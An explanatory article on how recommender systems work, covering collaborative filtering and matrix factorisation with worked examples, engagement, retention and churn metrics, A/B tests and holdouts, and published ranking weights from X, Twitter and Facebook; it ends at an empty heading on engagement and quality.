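# Recommender Systems Trained on User Behaviour: Engagement, Churn and the Ethics of Ranking

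## What recommender systems do and how their use is measured

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a particular person. The items may be videos, posts, songs, films, products or job advertisements, and they usually appear as a list, such as a feed, a homepage or a queue of what to play next. Unlike a search engine, a recommender usually works without a query, which helps when people could not have typed one. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of news, where readers cannot search for an event they have not heard of.

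Most recommenders use collaborative filtering, which predicts one person's response to an item from the recorded responses of many people. In a 2021 account of its system, YouTube gives the example of a viewer who likes certain tennis videos. If other people who like them also enjoy jazz videos, jazz may appear on her homepage even if she has never played any. YouTube also says that recommendations account for more of its viewing than channel subscriptions or search do.

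### From upload to screen

Companies keep most details of their recommenders private, but the general design is known. In *How Platform Recommenders Work*, Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022) pieced it together from company blogs, engineers' papers, journalism and leaked documents, and found much the same sequence of stages across platforms. To follow one item through these stages, suppose a bicycle mechanic uploads a twelve-minute video on straightening a bent wheel.

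The platform first runs the video through moderation, a set of mostly automated filters for problems such as nudity, copyright violations and spam. If a video trips a filter, the platform may remove it from the pool or keep it with a flag that lowers its rank later. The wheel video passes and joins billions of others. A woman who has watched a few cycling videos this month then opens the app.

Running a service's best model on billions of videos each time someone opens the app would take too much computing power. So a fast, rough stage called candidate generation first narrows the pool, on YouTube to hundreds or thousands of videos, according to Google's *Recommendation systems overview*. The sources of candidates vary by service. X, formerly Twitter, published the code of its For You feed in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. The documentation for the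 May release, X (2026), describes two sources: recent posts from accounts the user follows, and posts from everyone else that a model matches to the user's past activity.

The wheel video is new, so collaborative filtering has no record of who watched it. A recommender can use descriptions of the video's content instead. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes a system now in production at YouTube that gives every video a short string of code words, computed from features such as its text, images and sound. A language model, trained further on viewers' watch histories, then generates the code words of videos that a viewer is likely to engage with next. In principle, a video can become a candidate because it resembles others the viewer has watched, before many people have watched it.

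In the ranking stage, a larger model predicts how likely the viewer is to take various actions if she sees each candidate. X's model predicts fifteen such actions, including liking, replying, sharing, lingering on a post, blocking its author and reporting it. A formula called the value function combines the predictions into one score per candidate, with positive weights for actions like sharing and negative weights for actions like blocking. The system then sorts the candidates by score.

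A list sorted purely by score can be monotonous, with six wheel-repair videos in a row, for example. Platforms therefore adjust the order again, for instance by lowering the scores of repeated authors. Adding variety can also serve the platform's own interests. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) points out that a less varied feed may hold people's attention better in the short term but worsen their experience over a longer period, which would eventually reduce engagement.

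The viewer now sees perhaps a dozen videos, with the wheel repair third. She taps it and watches nine of its twelve minutes, but does not press "like". The platform logs all of this, including the missing like, and uses the log as training data. In the YouTube system that He and colleagues describe, the final stage of training treats the videos that users clicked as the right answers, and a hand-written reward determines how much each click counts. The next version of the model will therefore be slightly more likely to recommend wheel repair to people who resemble this viewer. It will learn nothing comparable from the thousands of videos she never saw, because she could not react to them.

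Several companies have begun to merge these stages. *Gryphon-v2* (2026) reports that a single model at Yandex Music, a Russian streaming service, replaced more than fifteen candidate generators and two rounds of ranking. *GenRec* (2026) describes a ranker that Netflix built on top of a large language model, and *TGR* (2026) describes Tencent's attempt to have one model produce the whole list. These changes affect how the systems work more than what they are built to achieve, because people still have to decide what counts as a good recommendation. Yandex's new model, for example, learned to rank by imitating a "teacher" that carried over the ranking preferences of the existing production system.

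### From ratings to behaviour

Early recommender systems relied on ratings. In the 1990s the GroupLens project collected ratings from readers of Usenet, a network of online discussion groups, and used them to predict how much other readers would like an article. Its site MovieLens did the same for films from 1997, and Netflix later gathered star ratings on a far larger scale. But most users rate few items. Jannach, Lerche and Zanker (2018) observe in *Recommending based on Implicit Feedback* that rating takes effort and has no obvious benefit for the person doing it, and that most items in Amazon's catalogue have no ratings. A company can, however, log what all its users do without asking them for anything extra. Researchers call this behaviour implicit feedback when they treat it as evidence of preference. YouTube said in 2021 that it took in more than 80 billion signals a day, including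 clicks, viewing times, likes and survey answers.

Engineers knew from the start that behaviour was an imperfect measure of what users liked. In *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (2008), Hu, Koren and Volinsky described a television recommender that relied on viewing records alone because they had no way to ask users for ratings. They noted that a record might show a television tuned to a channel while the viewer was asleep. A show that someone never watched was even harder to interpret, because she might dislike it or not know that it existed. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) described a much bigger system with the same difficulty, reporting that "we rarely observe the ground truth of user satisfaction". The engineers instead modelled the large quantity of noisy behaviour they could record.

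YouTube still asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and it trains a model on the responses to estimate how everyone else would have answered. But survey answers are scarce compared with clicks and minutes watched, and these systems still learn mostly from behaviour.

### Engagement, retention and churn

Companies summarise user behaviour with measures such as engagement and retention. The clearest public definitions come from a day-long workshop between academics and people from seven large platforms, written up in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024). The paper defines engagement as an action that a user takes on an item, such as clicking, liking, commenting or spending time watching. Retention isn't tied to a particular item. It measures a user's "active choice to use the platform", for example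 through daily active users, the number of people who use a service on a given day. Churn is the opposite of retention, and the churn rate is the share of users who leave in a given period.

People often use "engagement" loosely to cover retention as well, which obscures the difference between them. Suppose one user watches videos for three hours on a Monday and never returns, while another watches for ten minutes every day. After a week, the Monday user has watched 180 minutes and the daily user 70. The daily user catches up on the eighteenth day. After four weeks, the daily user has been active on 28 days and the Monday user on one. A company that judged its recommender by minutes watched in the first week would consider the Monday user the better result, but if it judged by daily active users, it would want to know why that user didn't return.

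A user who watches three hours of plumbing videos on Monday and never returns may have been satisfied with the service but had no further use for it after fixing a leaking sink. Another who opens the app for ten minutes every day may look forward to it or may do it out of habit. The usage figures are the same whatever the reason.

Churn also depends on how a company defines it. A subscriber's cancellation has a date, but people who drift away from a free app don't cancel, so the company must choose how long they can be inactive before it counts them as gone. With a seven-day cut-off, it would count anyone who didn't use the app during a two-week holiday as having churned and then returned. Someone who has paid for a film service since spring but watched nothing since June would count as churned if the company measured viewing, even though they are still a paying customer.

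How much each measure matters depends on the business. Stray and colleagues write that subscription services must maximise retention, yet current recommenders struggle with such long-term outcomes. A service funded by advertising earns money from each hour of attention, so engagement is more directly valuable to it, though it also needs people to return.

### A/B tests and holdouts

Companies use A/B tests to measure the effect of a change to a recommender system. They assign users at random to the old version or the new one and compare the two groups over the same days. Without this comparison, if viewing rose by 1% the week after a ranking change, the company couldn't tell whether the change or something else, such as the weather, had caused the rise. Random assignment means that the weather and the football season affect both groups alike, so with enough users, any remaining difference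 is probably due to the change. Yandex tested its merged model this way and found 1.41% more active users than with the old cascade of stages. A difference of that size is worthwhile for a mature service. Many of the effects that companies look for are smaller and can only be detected with very large groups.

An A/B test used to decide on a launch typically lasts a week or two. Some effects take longer to appear, so companies also keep holdouts (also called holdbacks), which are random groups of users who stay on an older or different version for months or years. In 2016, for example, Twitter began keeping a group of users on a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts with the newest first, and researchers were still using data from that group in 2022.

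Running an experiment for longer can reverse its result. Cunningham and colleagues report that when YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in the comparison group. In a roughly opposite experiment, Facebook removed several of the ranking terms that pushed down low-quality posts, notably clickbait and pages stuffed with advertisements, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions (an impression is one showing of one item to one user). After two years they were less active than other users.

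Even a long holdout only compares one group of viewers with another, so it misses how a ranking change affects creators or a user's friends. If creators respond to a new formula by making different videos, both groups will see those videos, and the comparison will not show the change.

### Four things a company can maximise

Critics often say that platforms "maximise engagement", and platforms often deny it. Both can be right, because "maximise" covers decisions that different people make over very different periods. Cunningham and colleagues separate these decisions into four levels.

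| Level | How the company uses it | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Company goal | Judges the performance of the whole company or a team | Daily active users, revenue, share of impressions that break the rules |
| Team goal | Compares users who received a team's new features with a holdout, usually over 6 to 12 months | Change in impressions, daily active users or item quality |
| Launch test | Decides whether to release one change, usually after 1 to 2 weeks | Change in clicks, impressions or item quality |
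| Ranking formula | Scores each item for each user | Predicted chance of a click, predicted quality |

"Quality" here means a score for an item that does not depend on who views it, such as a rating for spam or for how informative the item is.

The bottom row differs from the top one because a ranking formula has to score the wheel video for this viewer within a fraction of a second, so it needs quantities that a model can predict for one person and one item, such as a click. Whether she will still be using the service in March depends on hundreds of videos and on much else in her life, and it is unclear how much any single video contributes. Companies therefore rank by what they can predict and hope that this also achieves the company goal. Workshop participants described choosing the weights that would bring the most people back over the long run as a hard statistical problem on which the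 industry has no agreed method.

YouTube's 2012 change to its recommender shows how measures at different levels can disagree. Until then the recommender had relied heavily on clicks, and viewers kept clicking on videos with misleading titles. When the company added watch time to the formula, views immediately fell by 20%. The change would have failed badly on a launch test that counted clicks, but YouTube went ahead and later reported that retention had risen. The formula "maximised engagement" both before and after 2012, but that description hides the change from one kind of engagement to another and the longer-term goal that justified it.

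YouTube now tells video creators that its algorithm aims to help viewers find what they want to watch and to maximise their long-term satisfaction. Satisfaction is not among the typical measures at any of the four levels. A company can try to measure it through surveys, as YouTube does, or infer it from whether people watch and come back. The inference has some basis, since people choose to open an app and tend to return to things they value.

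Cristos Goodrow, the engineer who wrote YouTube's 2021 account of its recommendation system, admitted that he had sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language or improving his cooking. Those nights look like success in the logs, which show clicks, long watch times and another day as an active user. His example raises the question of whether a system serves people when it gets them to do more of something.

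## How collaborative filtering works

Collaborative filtering starts from a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. Each cell holds what the service has recorded about that user and item, such as a star rating, a purchase or the number of minutes watched. Most cells are empty. The system uses the filled cells of many users to estimate what an empty cell would hold, then recommends the items with the highest estimates. The table contains no description of the items, so the calculation is the same for films, restaurants and pet supplies.

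Content-based filtering instead matches the features of an item to a profile of the user. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) gives the example of the Music Genome Project, which the internet radio service Pandora uses. Trained analysts score each song on hundreds of musical characteristics, so Pandora can recommend a song that nobody has played yet if its scores resemble those of a listener's favourites. But someone has to produce these descriptions, and the descriptions may leave out what matters most. Amazon's patent application *Collaborative recommendations using item-to-item similarity mappings* (2000) points out that content-based methods generally have no way to judge an item's quality. Two thrillers can share a director, a star and a running time even if one is dull, a difference that viewers' ratings would show.

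### Similar users

Suppose four people have rated four films from one to five stars, except that Ana has not seen *Jaws*.

| | *Alien* | *Heat* | *Mamma Mia!* | *Jaws* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 4 | 1 | ? |
| Ben | 4 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Chloe | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Dev | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

The earliest systems found users whose ratings resembled Ana's and averaged their ratings of *Jaws*, giving closer matches more weight. A common measure of resemblance is cosine similarity, which treats each person's ratings as an arrow and measures the angle between two arrows. It is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It equals the sum of the products of the two people's ratings for each film, divided by the product of the arrows' lengths.

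On the three films they have both rated, Ana has (5, 4, 1) and Ben has (4, 5, 1). The products add up to 20 + 20 + 1 = 41. Each arrow has a length of √(25 + 16 + 1) = √42, so the similarity is 41/42, or 0.98. The same steps give 0.51 for Ana and Chloe and 0.61 for Ana and Dev. Ana's predicted rating for *Jaws* is then

$$\frac{0.98 \times 5 + 0.51 \times 1 + 0.61 \times 2}{0.98 + 0.51 + 0.61} \approx 3.2$$

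A plain average of the three ratings would be 2.7, so the weights have moved the prediction towards Ben's rating. The prediction still looks low for someone who loves *Alien* and *Heat*. Even people with opposite tastes come out as somewhat similar, because star ratings are all positive numbers.

The usual remedy is to subtract each person's average rating first. Ana's three ratings average 3.33, so they become (1.67, 0.67, −2.33). Chloe's become (−1.67, −0.67, 2.33), the exact opposite, so her similarity to Ana falls from 0.51 to −1. Ben's similarity to Ana is now 0.88 and Dev's is −0.84. To predict Ana's rating of *Jaws*, the system takes how far each other person's rating of the film was above or below their own average and multiplies it by their similarity to Ana. It adds up the results, divides by the sum of the similarities (ignoring minus signs) and adds Ana's average, which gives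 4.6. Because Chloe's similarity to Ana is negative, her dislike of *Jaws* raises Ana's predicted rating.

### Similar items

*Amazon.com Recommendations* (Linden, Smith and York, 2003) describes Amazon's recommender system at a time when the company had more than 29 million customers and several million products. The system could not compare a customer with 29 million others in the half-second or so before her page had to load. Shortcuts made the recommendations worse. If the system compared her with only a sample of customers, it would find poorer matches, and if it dropped unpopular products, it could never recommend them.

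Amazon's engineers compared the columns of the table instead of the rows. Two products count as similar if the same customers tend to buy both. For each product, the program finds the customers who bought it, lists what else they bought, and computes how similar the product is to each item on that list. This takes a long time, but the program can run in advance. When a customer arrives, the site only has to look up the products most similar to those she has bought and merge the lists. The time this takes depends on how many products she has bought, not on the size of the shop.

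Based on the ratings from Ben, Chloe and Dev in the film table, *Jaws* has a cosine similarity of almost 1 with *Alien*, 0.97 with *Heat* and 0.51 with *Mamma Mia!*. The average of Ana's ratings for the two closest films, *Alien* and *Heat*, weighted by similarity, gives a predicted rating of 4.5 for *Jaws*.

Comparing items has other advantages for large shops. A product may have thousands of buyers, while most customers have bought only a few things, so similarities between products rest on more data and change more slowly than similarities between customers. Linden and colleagues reported good recommendations from as few as two or three purchases. Hu and colleagues noted that the results are also easier to explain, because customers recognise the things they bought but don't know the people whose purchases resemble theirs.

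### Matrix factorisation

The comparisons above, which researchers call neighbourhood methods, depend on overlap. If no one has watched both films in a pair, their similarity is zero or undefined, even if the two audiences have similar tastes. Matrix factorisation can link such films indirectly. It gives every user and every item a short list of numbers, typically 20 to 100 of them, and predicts a user's response to an item from the user's list and the item's list.

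Suppose each list has only two numbers, which happen to correspond roughly to suspense and romance. A viewer has (0.9, 0.1) and a film has (0.8, 0.3). The predicted score is the dot product of the two lists, found by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. A romantic film with (0.1, 0.9) would score only 0.18 for the same viewer.

Nobody decides in advance what the numbers stand for. The program starts with arbitrary values and adjusts them until the dot products come close to the recorded responses. If *p* is a user's list, *q* an item's list and *r* the recorded response, it looks for the lists that minimise

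$$\sum_{\text{known } (u,i)} \left[ (r_{ui} - q_i \cdot p_u)^2 + \lambda \left( \|q_i\|^2 + \|p_u\|^2 \right) \right]$$

The first term is the squared error of each prediction. The second is a penalty on large numbers, and λ sets its strength. Without this penalty, a model with 50 numbers for each user could match someone's ten known ratings perfectly and still predict the eleventh badly. The penalty keeps the numbers small unless many ratings consistently support larger ones.

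One common way to fit the lists is to go through the responses one at a time. Suppose the viewer loved the film, so the recorded response is 1 and the prediction of 0.75 was too low by 0.25. The program adds to each list a small multiple of the other, proportional to the error. With a step size of 0.1, and leaving out the penalty, the viewer's list becomes (0.920, 0.108) and the film's becomes (0.823, 0.303). Their dot product rises to 0.79. Because the film's list is used in predictions for every viewer, this response also slightly changes the film's score for other viewers.

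Some people rate harshly and some films please almost everyone, so much of the variation in ratings has little to do with how well a person and a film match. Koren and colleagues therefore add a separate number for each user and each item. In their example, the average rating is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* gets 0.5 more than average, and Joe gives 0.3 less than average. Joe's predicted rating of *Titanic* is therefore 3.9 before the dot product adjusts it for his tastes.

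The numbers a model fits to each film can correspond to recognisable qualities. In a model trained on data from the Netflix Prize, a public contest to predict the company's star ratings, the first number put lowbrow comedies and horror films such as *Freddy vs. Jason* at one end and serious films with strong female leads, such as *Sophie's Choice*, at the other. The second separated quirky independent films from mainstream ones. The model had received no information about genre, plot or cast, only the number of stars each person gave each film.

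### When the data are behaviour

Star ratings include dislikes as well as likes, so a program can fit its lists to the filled cells and ignore the empty ones. A viewing log doesn't record dislikes, so a program that ignored the empty cells could predict that everyone will watch everything and never make an error. The program therefore has to use the empty cells too, even though an unwatched show isn't necessarily a disliked one.

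Hu and colleagues dealt with this by splitting each record into two numbers. *Preference* is 1 if the person watched any of a show and 0 otherwise. *Confidence* is 1 + α*r*, where *r* is the number of times she watched it through, and α = 40 worked well on their television data. An unwatched show has a confidence of 1, a show watched once has 41, and a show watched twice has 81. The program then fits its lists to every cell in the table, multiplying each squared error by the confidence.

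With the same score of 0.75, the error is 0.25 if the viewer watched the show once, and the penalty is 41 × 0.25² = 2.56. If she never watched it, the error is three times as large, but the penalty is only 1 × 0.75² = 0.56. Because this penalty is small, the model can give a high score to a show she hasn't watched if people with similar histories have watched it, and these are the shows it recommends.

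More viewing raises the confidence but leaves the preference at 1. Hu and colleagues had a good reason for this, because someone may have seen her favourite film only once and watch a series every week that she likes less.

### What large platforms run now

Many services now use two-tower networks to find candidates. One neural network, or "tower", turns a user's history into a list of numbers, and another turns each item into a list of the same length. The score is again the dot product of the two lists. The main difference from matrix factorisation is that the networks compute the lists from features instead of learning a separate list for every user and item, so a new item can have a usable list as soon as someone uploads it. The service can also store the item lists and search them quickly.

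According to helloai's *X just open sourced its algorithm*, X uses a two-tower model to pick a few thousand candidate posts for the For You feed. The towers are transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models. Another transformer then ranks the candidates. Engineers adapted this ranking model from the language model Grok-1 and added a mask that isolates the candidates from one another during scoring, according to the documentation for xAI's *Phoenix* (2026). The developers wrote that they had removed "every single hand-engineered feature", leaving the model to learn from behaviour what engineers used to specify. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* questions how much the partial code clarifies.

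Sequence models also take account of the order in which a viewer watched titles. Basic matrix factorisation gives her one list of numbers, regardless of what she watched most recently. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) built a model of viewing at Netflix that recalculates the list from her history. It gives each title she has watched a weight, combines the weighted titles into a list representing her current tastes, and takes the dot product of that list with the one for each available title. Like the older models, it learns about titles from viewing alone. It placed *Despicable Me 4* close to *Sonic the Hedgehog 2* and far from the adult drama *A Man in Full*.

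Generative recommenders, such as the YouTube system that outputs the code words of the next video, can work without the dot product. YouTube's code words also describe a video's content, so the system is partly content-based. But all these models still learn from many people's records which items tend to follow which, and apply those patterns to one person's history.

### How much the newer methods add

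Zielnicki and colleagues used their model to estimate what would happen if Netflix replaced its recommender with something simpler. They fitted it to 35 days of viewing by about two million US members in early 2025. Engagement here means the chance that a member watches anything on a given day, and concentration means how much of the viewing goes to a few titles.

| Replacement | Change in engagement | Change in concentration |
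|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +37.5% |
| The same popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |

By this estimate, a list of the most popular titles would keep 88% of Netflix's engagement. Matrix factorisation would recover most of the rest, and the methods developed since account for the last 4%. Judging by Netflix's valuations, even that 4% is worth a great deal of money.

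The figures come from a simulation, though the team tested the model behind it. In a five-week experiment, they showed some kinds of title more often and others less often to eight groups of about a million people each. The model's predictions of how viewing would shift had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual shifts. The comparison used a basic, untuned version of matrix factorisation, so a well-tuned one might lose less than 4%. But people would probably come to trust a worse recommender less, which the simulation does not account for. Almost all the researchers worked for Netflix and had a financial stake in it. They also declined to say how much the recommender benefits viewers, because their model describes what people choose and not why.

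Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) write in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* that recommendations drive about 80% of viewing on Netflix. That figure is the share of viewing that came through a recommendation. It is compatible with a loss of only 16% under random recommendations, because many viewers would otherwise have searched for the same title or settled on another.

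Zielnicki and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They compared people the recommender had chosen to show a title to with average members who had not been shown it. About half of the difference in viewing arose because the chosen people were more likely to watch the title anyway.

### New items and popular items

Collaborative filtering can do little when a row or column is empty, which is known as the cold-start problem. A service can ask new users to choose some favourites, or show them whatever is popular until they have built up a history. For new items, it can use descriptions. Zielnicki and colleagues compared title lists learned from viewing with lists based on human tags, cast and genre. The lists based on descriptions gave better predictions until the model had data from around 30% of the two million members, after which the lists learned from viewing did better.

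A service can also show a new item to some people and see how they react. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* (2026), a user's reading of X's published code, reports that X can test a new post from an account with fewer than 50,000 followers by showing it to strangers, at around the sixteenth place in their feeds. Since December, X has done this only with people who read the post's language.

Older items can also have too little data. Suppose a viewer would enjoy an obscure Danish police series more than anything else on the service. Few people have watched the series, so the model has too little data to predict that she would like it. It has plenty of data showing that people in general like this month's hit, so it recommends the hit instead. Researchers call this tendency popularity bias.

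Better models can make recommendations less concentrated on popular titles. Aridor and colleagues analysed an experiment on 8.6 million Netflix subscribers over 60 days in 2025. One group kept the existing recommender while the other received every improvement that Netflix released during that time. The improvements moved recommendations away from the most popular 5% of titles and towards moderately popular ones. Concentration fell by 5.7% for recommendations and 1.2% for plays, and viewing hours rose by 0.37%. The least popular half of the catalogue gained almost nothing, probably because it still had too little data for better models to use. The number of titles that subscribers watched for at least half an hour, or in full if shorter, was 1.3% higher in the improved group. The share of plays that earned a thumbs-up fell slightly, perhaps because some of the extra plays were of titles subscribers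 would otherwise have skipped.

### The feedback loop

A recommender learns from users' reactions to what it has shown them, and what it learns determines what it shows next. Chance differences in early reactions can therefore have lasting effects. Suppose a music service adds two songs, and half of all listeners would like each of them. It plays each song to ten people. By chance, six like the first song and four like the second. If the service now always plays the song with the better record, it will play only the first. As more people hear that song, its record will settle at around 50%, which is still higher than the second song's 40%. The second song is never played again, so the service never collects the data that would show that listeners like the two equally.

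To avoid this, services show some items that their models would not have ranked highly, a practice called exploration. Netflix does this, and Zielnicki and colleagues used the resulting variation to separate the effect of a recommendation from the viewer's existing tastes. Exploration gives some people worse recommendations today so that the system can make better ones later.

The loop also affects what a system learns about a person. Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that recommending a typical title to an average member roughly triples the chance that she will watch it. Some of what a log records as her taste therefore results from where the service placed titles on her screen. If she watches three crime series because they were at the top of her homepage, the next version of the model is more likely to put a fourth one there. If she gets tired of crime series and leaves the service, she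 stops adding to the data.

### What the record leaves out

Someone who would love opera but has never come across one on the service has the same empty cells for opera as someone who would hate it. Collaborative filtering can still guess her taste if opera lovers tend to resemble her in other ways. The guess will be worse if her combination of tastes is rare, because few other people's records are informative about her.

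The record also doesn't show why people bought or watched something. Hu and colleagues mention people who buy a gift they wouldn't want themselves, and viewers who watch a programme only because it followed another on the same channel. Koren and colleagues add that members of a household may share an account and use it at different times. A father whose daughter watches cartoons on his account every afternoon will get cartoons in the evening, unless the model can detect from the time of day that the viewer has changed. A larger table helps with some of these problems. For example, if millions of accounts show cartoons in the afternoon and dramas at night, a model can learn the pattern without any data on the reason for it.

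Collaborative filtering can miss regret, because people who enjoyed a video and people who wished they had skipped it can leave the same record. Suppose thousands of people watch a video to the end and most of them regret it. If the service logs only viewing, the model will learn that people similar to these viewers are likely to finish the video. It will recommend the video to those people, they will finish it, and its prediction will be correct. More viewing data would make such predictions more accurate without revealing the regret.

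## Engagement as the target of ranking

In its basic form, the value function that turns a model's predictions into a score multiplies the probability of each action by a weight and adds up the results:

$$\text{score} = w_{\text{like}} \, P(\text{like}) + w_{\text{comment}} \, P(\text{comment}) + \dots$$

Suppose a model is ranking a friend's holiday photo and a neighbour's complaint about parking. It predicts a 10% chance that the viewer will like the photo and a 1% chance that they will comment on it. For the complaint, both chances are 4%. If likes and comments have equal weights, the photo scores 0.11 and the complaint 0.08, so the photo goes first. If a comment counts five times as much as a like, the photo scores 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 and the complaint 0.04 + 0.20 = 0.24, so the complaint goes first.

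The order flips when a comment's weight reaches twice that of a like. More data would make the four probabilities more accurate, but it wouldn't show whether a comment is worth more than two likes. Someone at the company has to decide that, based on what they think the feed is for.

A company could run experiments to find which weights bring the most people back, but treating return visits as the test of a good feed is itself a value judgement. The experiments also have to be so large and so long that platforms can try only a few of the possible combinations. At the industry workshop that Cunningham and colleagues wrote up, participants said that actions which take time or effort, such as a long comment or a bookmark, tend to matter more for retention than quick ones.

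### Published weights

In 2018 Facebook rebuilt its feed around what it called meaningful social interactions. According to internal documents reported by the Wall Street Journal in 2021, a like earned one point, an emoji reaction five and a "significant" comment thirty. A TikTok document that the New York Times described the same year contained a similar formula, a weighted sum of predicted likes, comments, plays and playing time.

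Twitter published its ranking formula in March 2023. CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, an early reading by a research centre at New York University, put a like at half a retweet, a reply at 27 retweets and a reply that the author answered at 75. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, another reading, gives 13.5 for a reply, so Twitter probably changed the figure. Even at 13.5, a reply counts 27 times as much as a like. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* welcomed the fact that the formula left out how long people paused on a tweet, because people pause on trashy posts that they would never choose to share.

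X published a new set of weights in August 2026. Social Media Today listed the main ones, in round numbers:

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 |
| Replying, quoting or sharing by private message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Blocking the author | −31 |
| Marking "not interested" | −43 |
| Muting the author | −59 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

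With these weights, and counting comments as replies, the holiday photo would score 0.10 and the parking complaint 0.22. A one-in-a-thousand chance that the viewer would report the complaint would lower its score by 0.234, to just below zero.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's account of the code, explains that the weights multiply the chance that a particular viewer will take an action, and that the formula doesn't count the reports a post has already received. Some users misread the weights after the release, dividing 234 for a report by 0.5 for a like and concluding that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are also far rarer than likes, so they need a large weight to have much effect. If viewers liked one post in fifty and reported one in 50,000, likes would add 0.01 to the average score and reports would subtract about 0.005. A published weight therefore reflects both a judgement about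 how much an action matters and a correction for how often it happens, and outsiders can't separate the two without knowing the typical probabilities.

The same blogger counts about sixty predictions for each post, compared with the fifteen that X listed in earlier documentation. They now include viewing time, which is weighted at 0.004 per second. The system adds everything up and then adjusts the total. For example, it multiplies the score by 0.75 for posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow, and for replies and reposts from accounts she does follow.

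X also keeps changing the weights. Mick reports that the penalty for "not interested" grew from 43.2 in August to 55.72 in December. The weight of a like also rose, to 0.708, so the penalty equalled slightly fewer likes in December than in August. X has also built a rule that ignores predicted replies to posts it has labelled as fishing for replies, though Mick couldn't confirm from the public code that the rule is in force.

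Meta tells the public much less about Facebook. It says the feed uses more than 100 prediction models, and it describes many of them, including one that predicts how many further comments a post will get if the user comments on it. It doesn't publish the weights, and it says the influence of each prediction varies with the person and the post. In 2021 Facebook stopped counting predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts. Two other platforms at the workshop said they also had special ranking rules for political and health content.

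### The weight on replies

The parking complaint has a real counterpart on X. Nikita Bier, the company's former head of product, said in an August 2026 post on X, quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), that predicting replies had been the largest cause of people seeing "ragebait", because angry replies led the system to show them more of the same. X had therefore given the reply prediction what he called a 15x boost for posts by friends, which he said cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. In the code, the change adds 15 to the usual weight of 5, so replies to these posts count four times as much as other replies. Changing this one weight may have altered the tone of the whole feed, but the only evidence for the size of the effect is Bier's statement.

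*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) prompted his comment. The researchers asked 715 American users of X about their values in autumn 2024, and used a language model to label the values expressed by posts in those users' feeds. Posts from the accounts people followed matched their stated values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the values that made the algorithm more likely to promote a post correlated at −0.15 with the user's own.

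The researchers also found that reposts matched people's values best, with correlations of 0.41 for Democrats and 0.28 for Republicans. Likes came next, at 0.25 and 0.22. Replies hardly matched at all, at −0.07 and 0.06, presumably because people often reply to disagree. If the algorithm weighted replies heavily, as it did in 2023, it would learn to show people things they object to. Epstein and colleagues say that the explanation for replies still needs a causal test. It also rests on little data, since only about 65 of the 961 recorded actions (6.8%) were replies.

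### Evidence that engagement ranking increases use

The workshop is the source of much of what outsiders know about how engagement ranking affects use. It had 18 participants, from seven large platforms, three universities and one institute, plus former employees of an eighth platform. They spent eight hours revising 20 propositions the organisers had drafted, and the paper gives the public evidence for each where there is any. Where it says only that "multiple platforms reported" something, readers can't tell which platforms or check the figures. Much of the public evidence comes from leaked Facebook documents, so it covers Facebook better than other platforms. The organisers believed that platforms should make more use of signals other than engagement, so they had little reason to exaggerate how well engagement works, but the platform employees may have had a reason to do so.

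Several of these platforms said they had kept some users on a chronological feed for months or years, and that these users spent much less time on the service and came back less often. Figures from a few tests are public. In 2018 Facebook gave some users a semi-chronological feed, and after ten days they were spending 3% less time on the service. Cunningham (2023), in *Ranking by Engagement*, adds that the comments, reactions and other interactions Facebook counted as meaningful fell by about 20%. Time spent was still declining when the test ended, so the eventual loss would probably have been larger. Similar feeds in 2020 caused larger drops over three months.

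*Bonsai* (2025) reports that in November 2021, the 1% of users with a chronological feed in Twitter's long-running holdout saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users. This may be partly because someone who follows forty accounts that rarely post can reach the end of a chronological feed.

Across such experiments, Cunningham estimates that engagement ranking raises daily active users by 1% to 9% and time spent by 10% or more. Most of the extra time therefore seems to come from longer visits by people who would have opened the app anyway.

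These comparisons do not isolate the effect of ranking by engagement, because the ranked feed is the company's production system, which uses many terms besides predicted engagement, and the "chronological" feed usually keeps some filters and variety rules. Like other holdouts, they also do not measure how creators would respond to a change in ranking.

More recent results are less uniform. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on X that turned the algorithmic feed on for some users and off for others. Turning it on increased engagement, but turning it off had only a small, statistically insignificant effect. This may be because people keep following accounts they found through the algorithmic feed, so those accounts still appear in their chronological feed. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimated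 that switching everyone to a chronological feed would reduce engagement on average but increase it in about a third of the months.

Ranking a feed by engagement doesn't necessarily maximise the time people spend on a service. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) used a browser extension to reorder people's feeds with social goals in mind. Time spent fell on Facebook and Reddit but rose on X.

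### Engagement and quality

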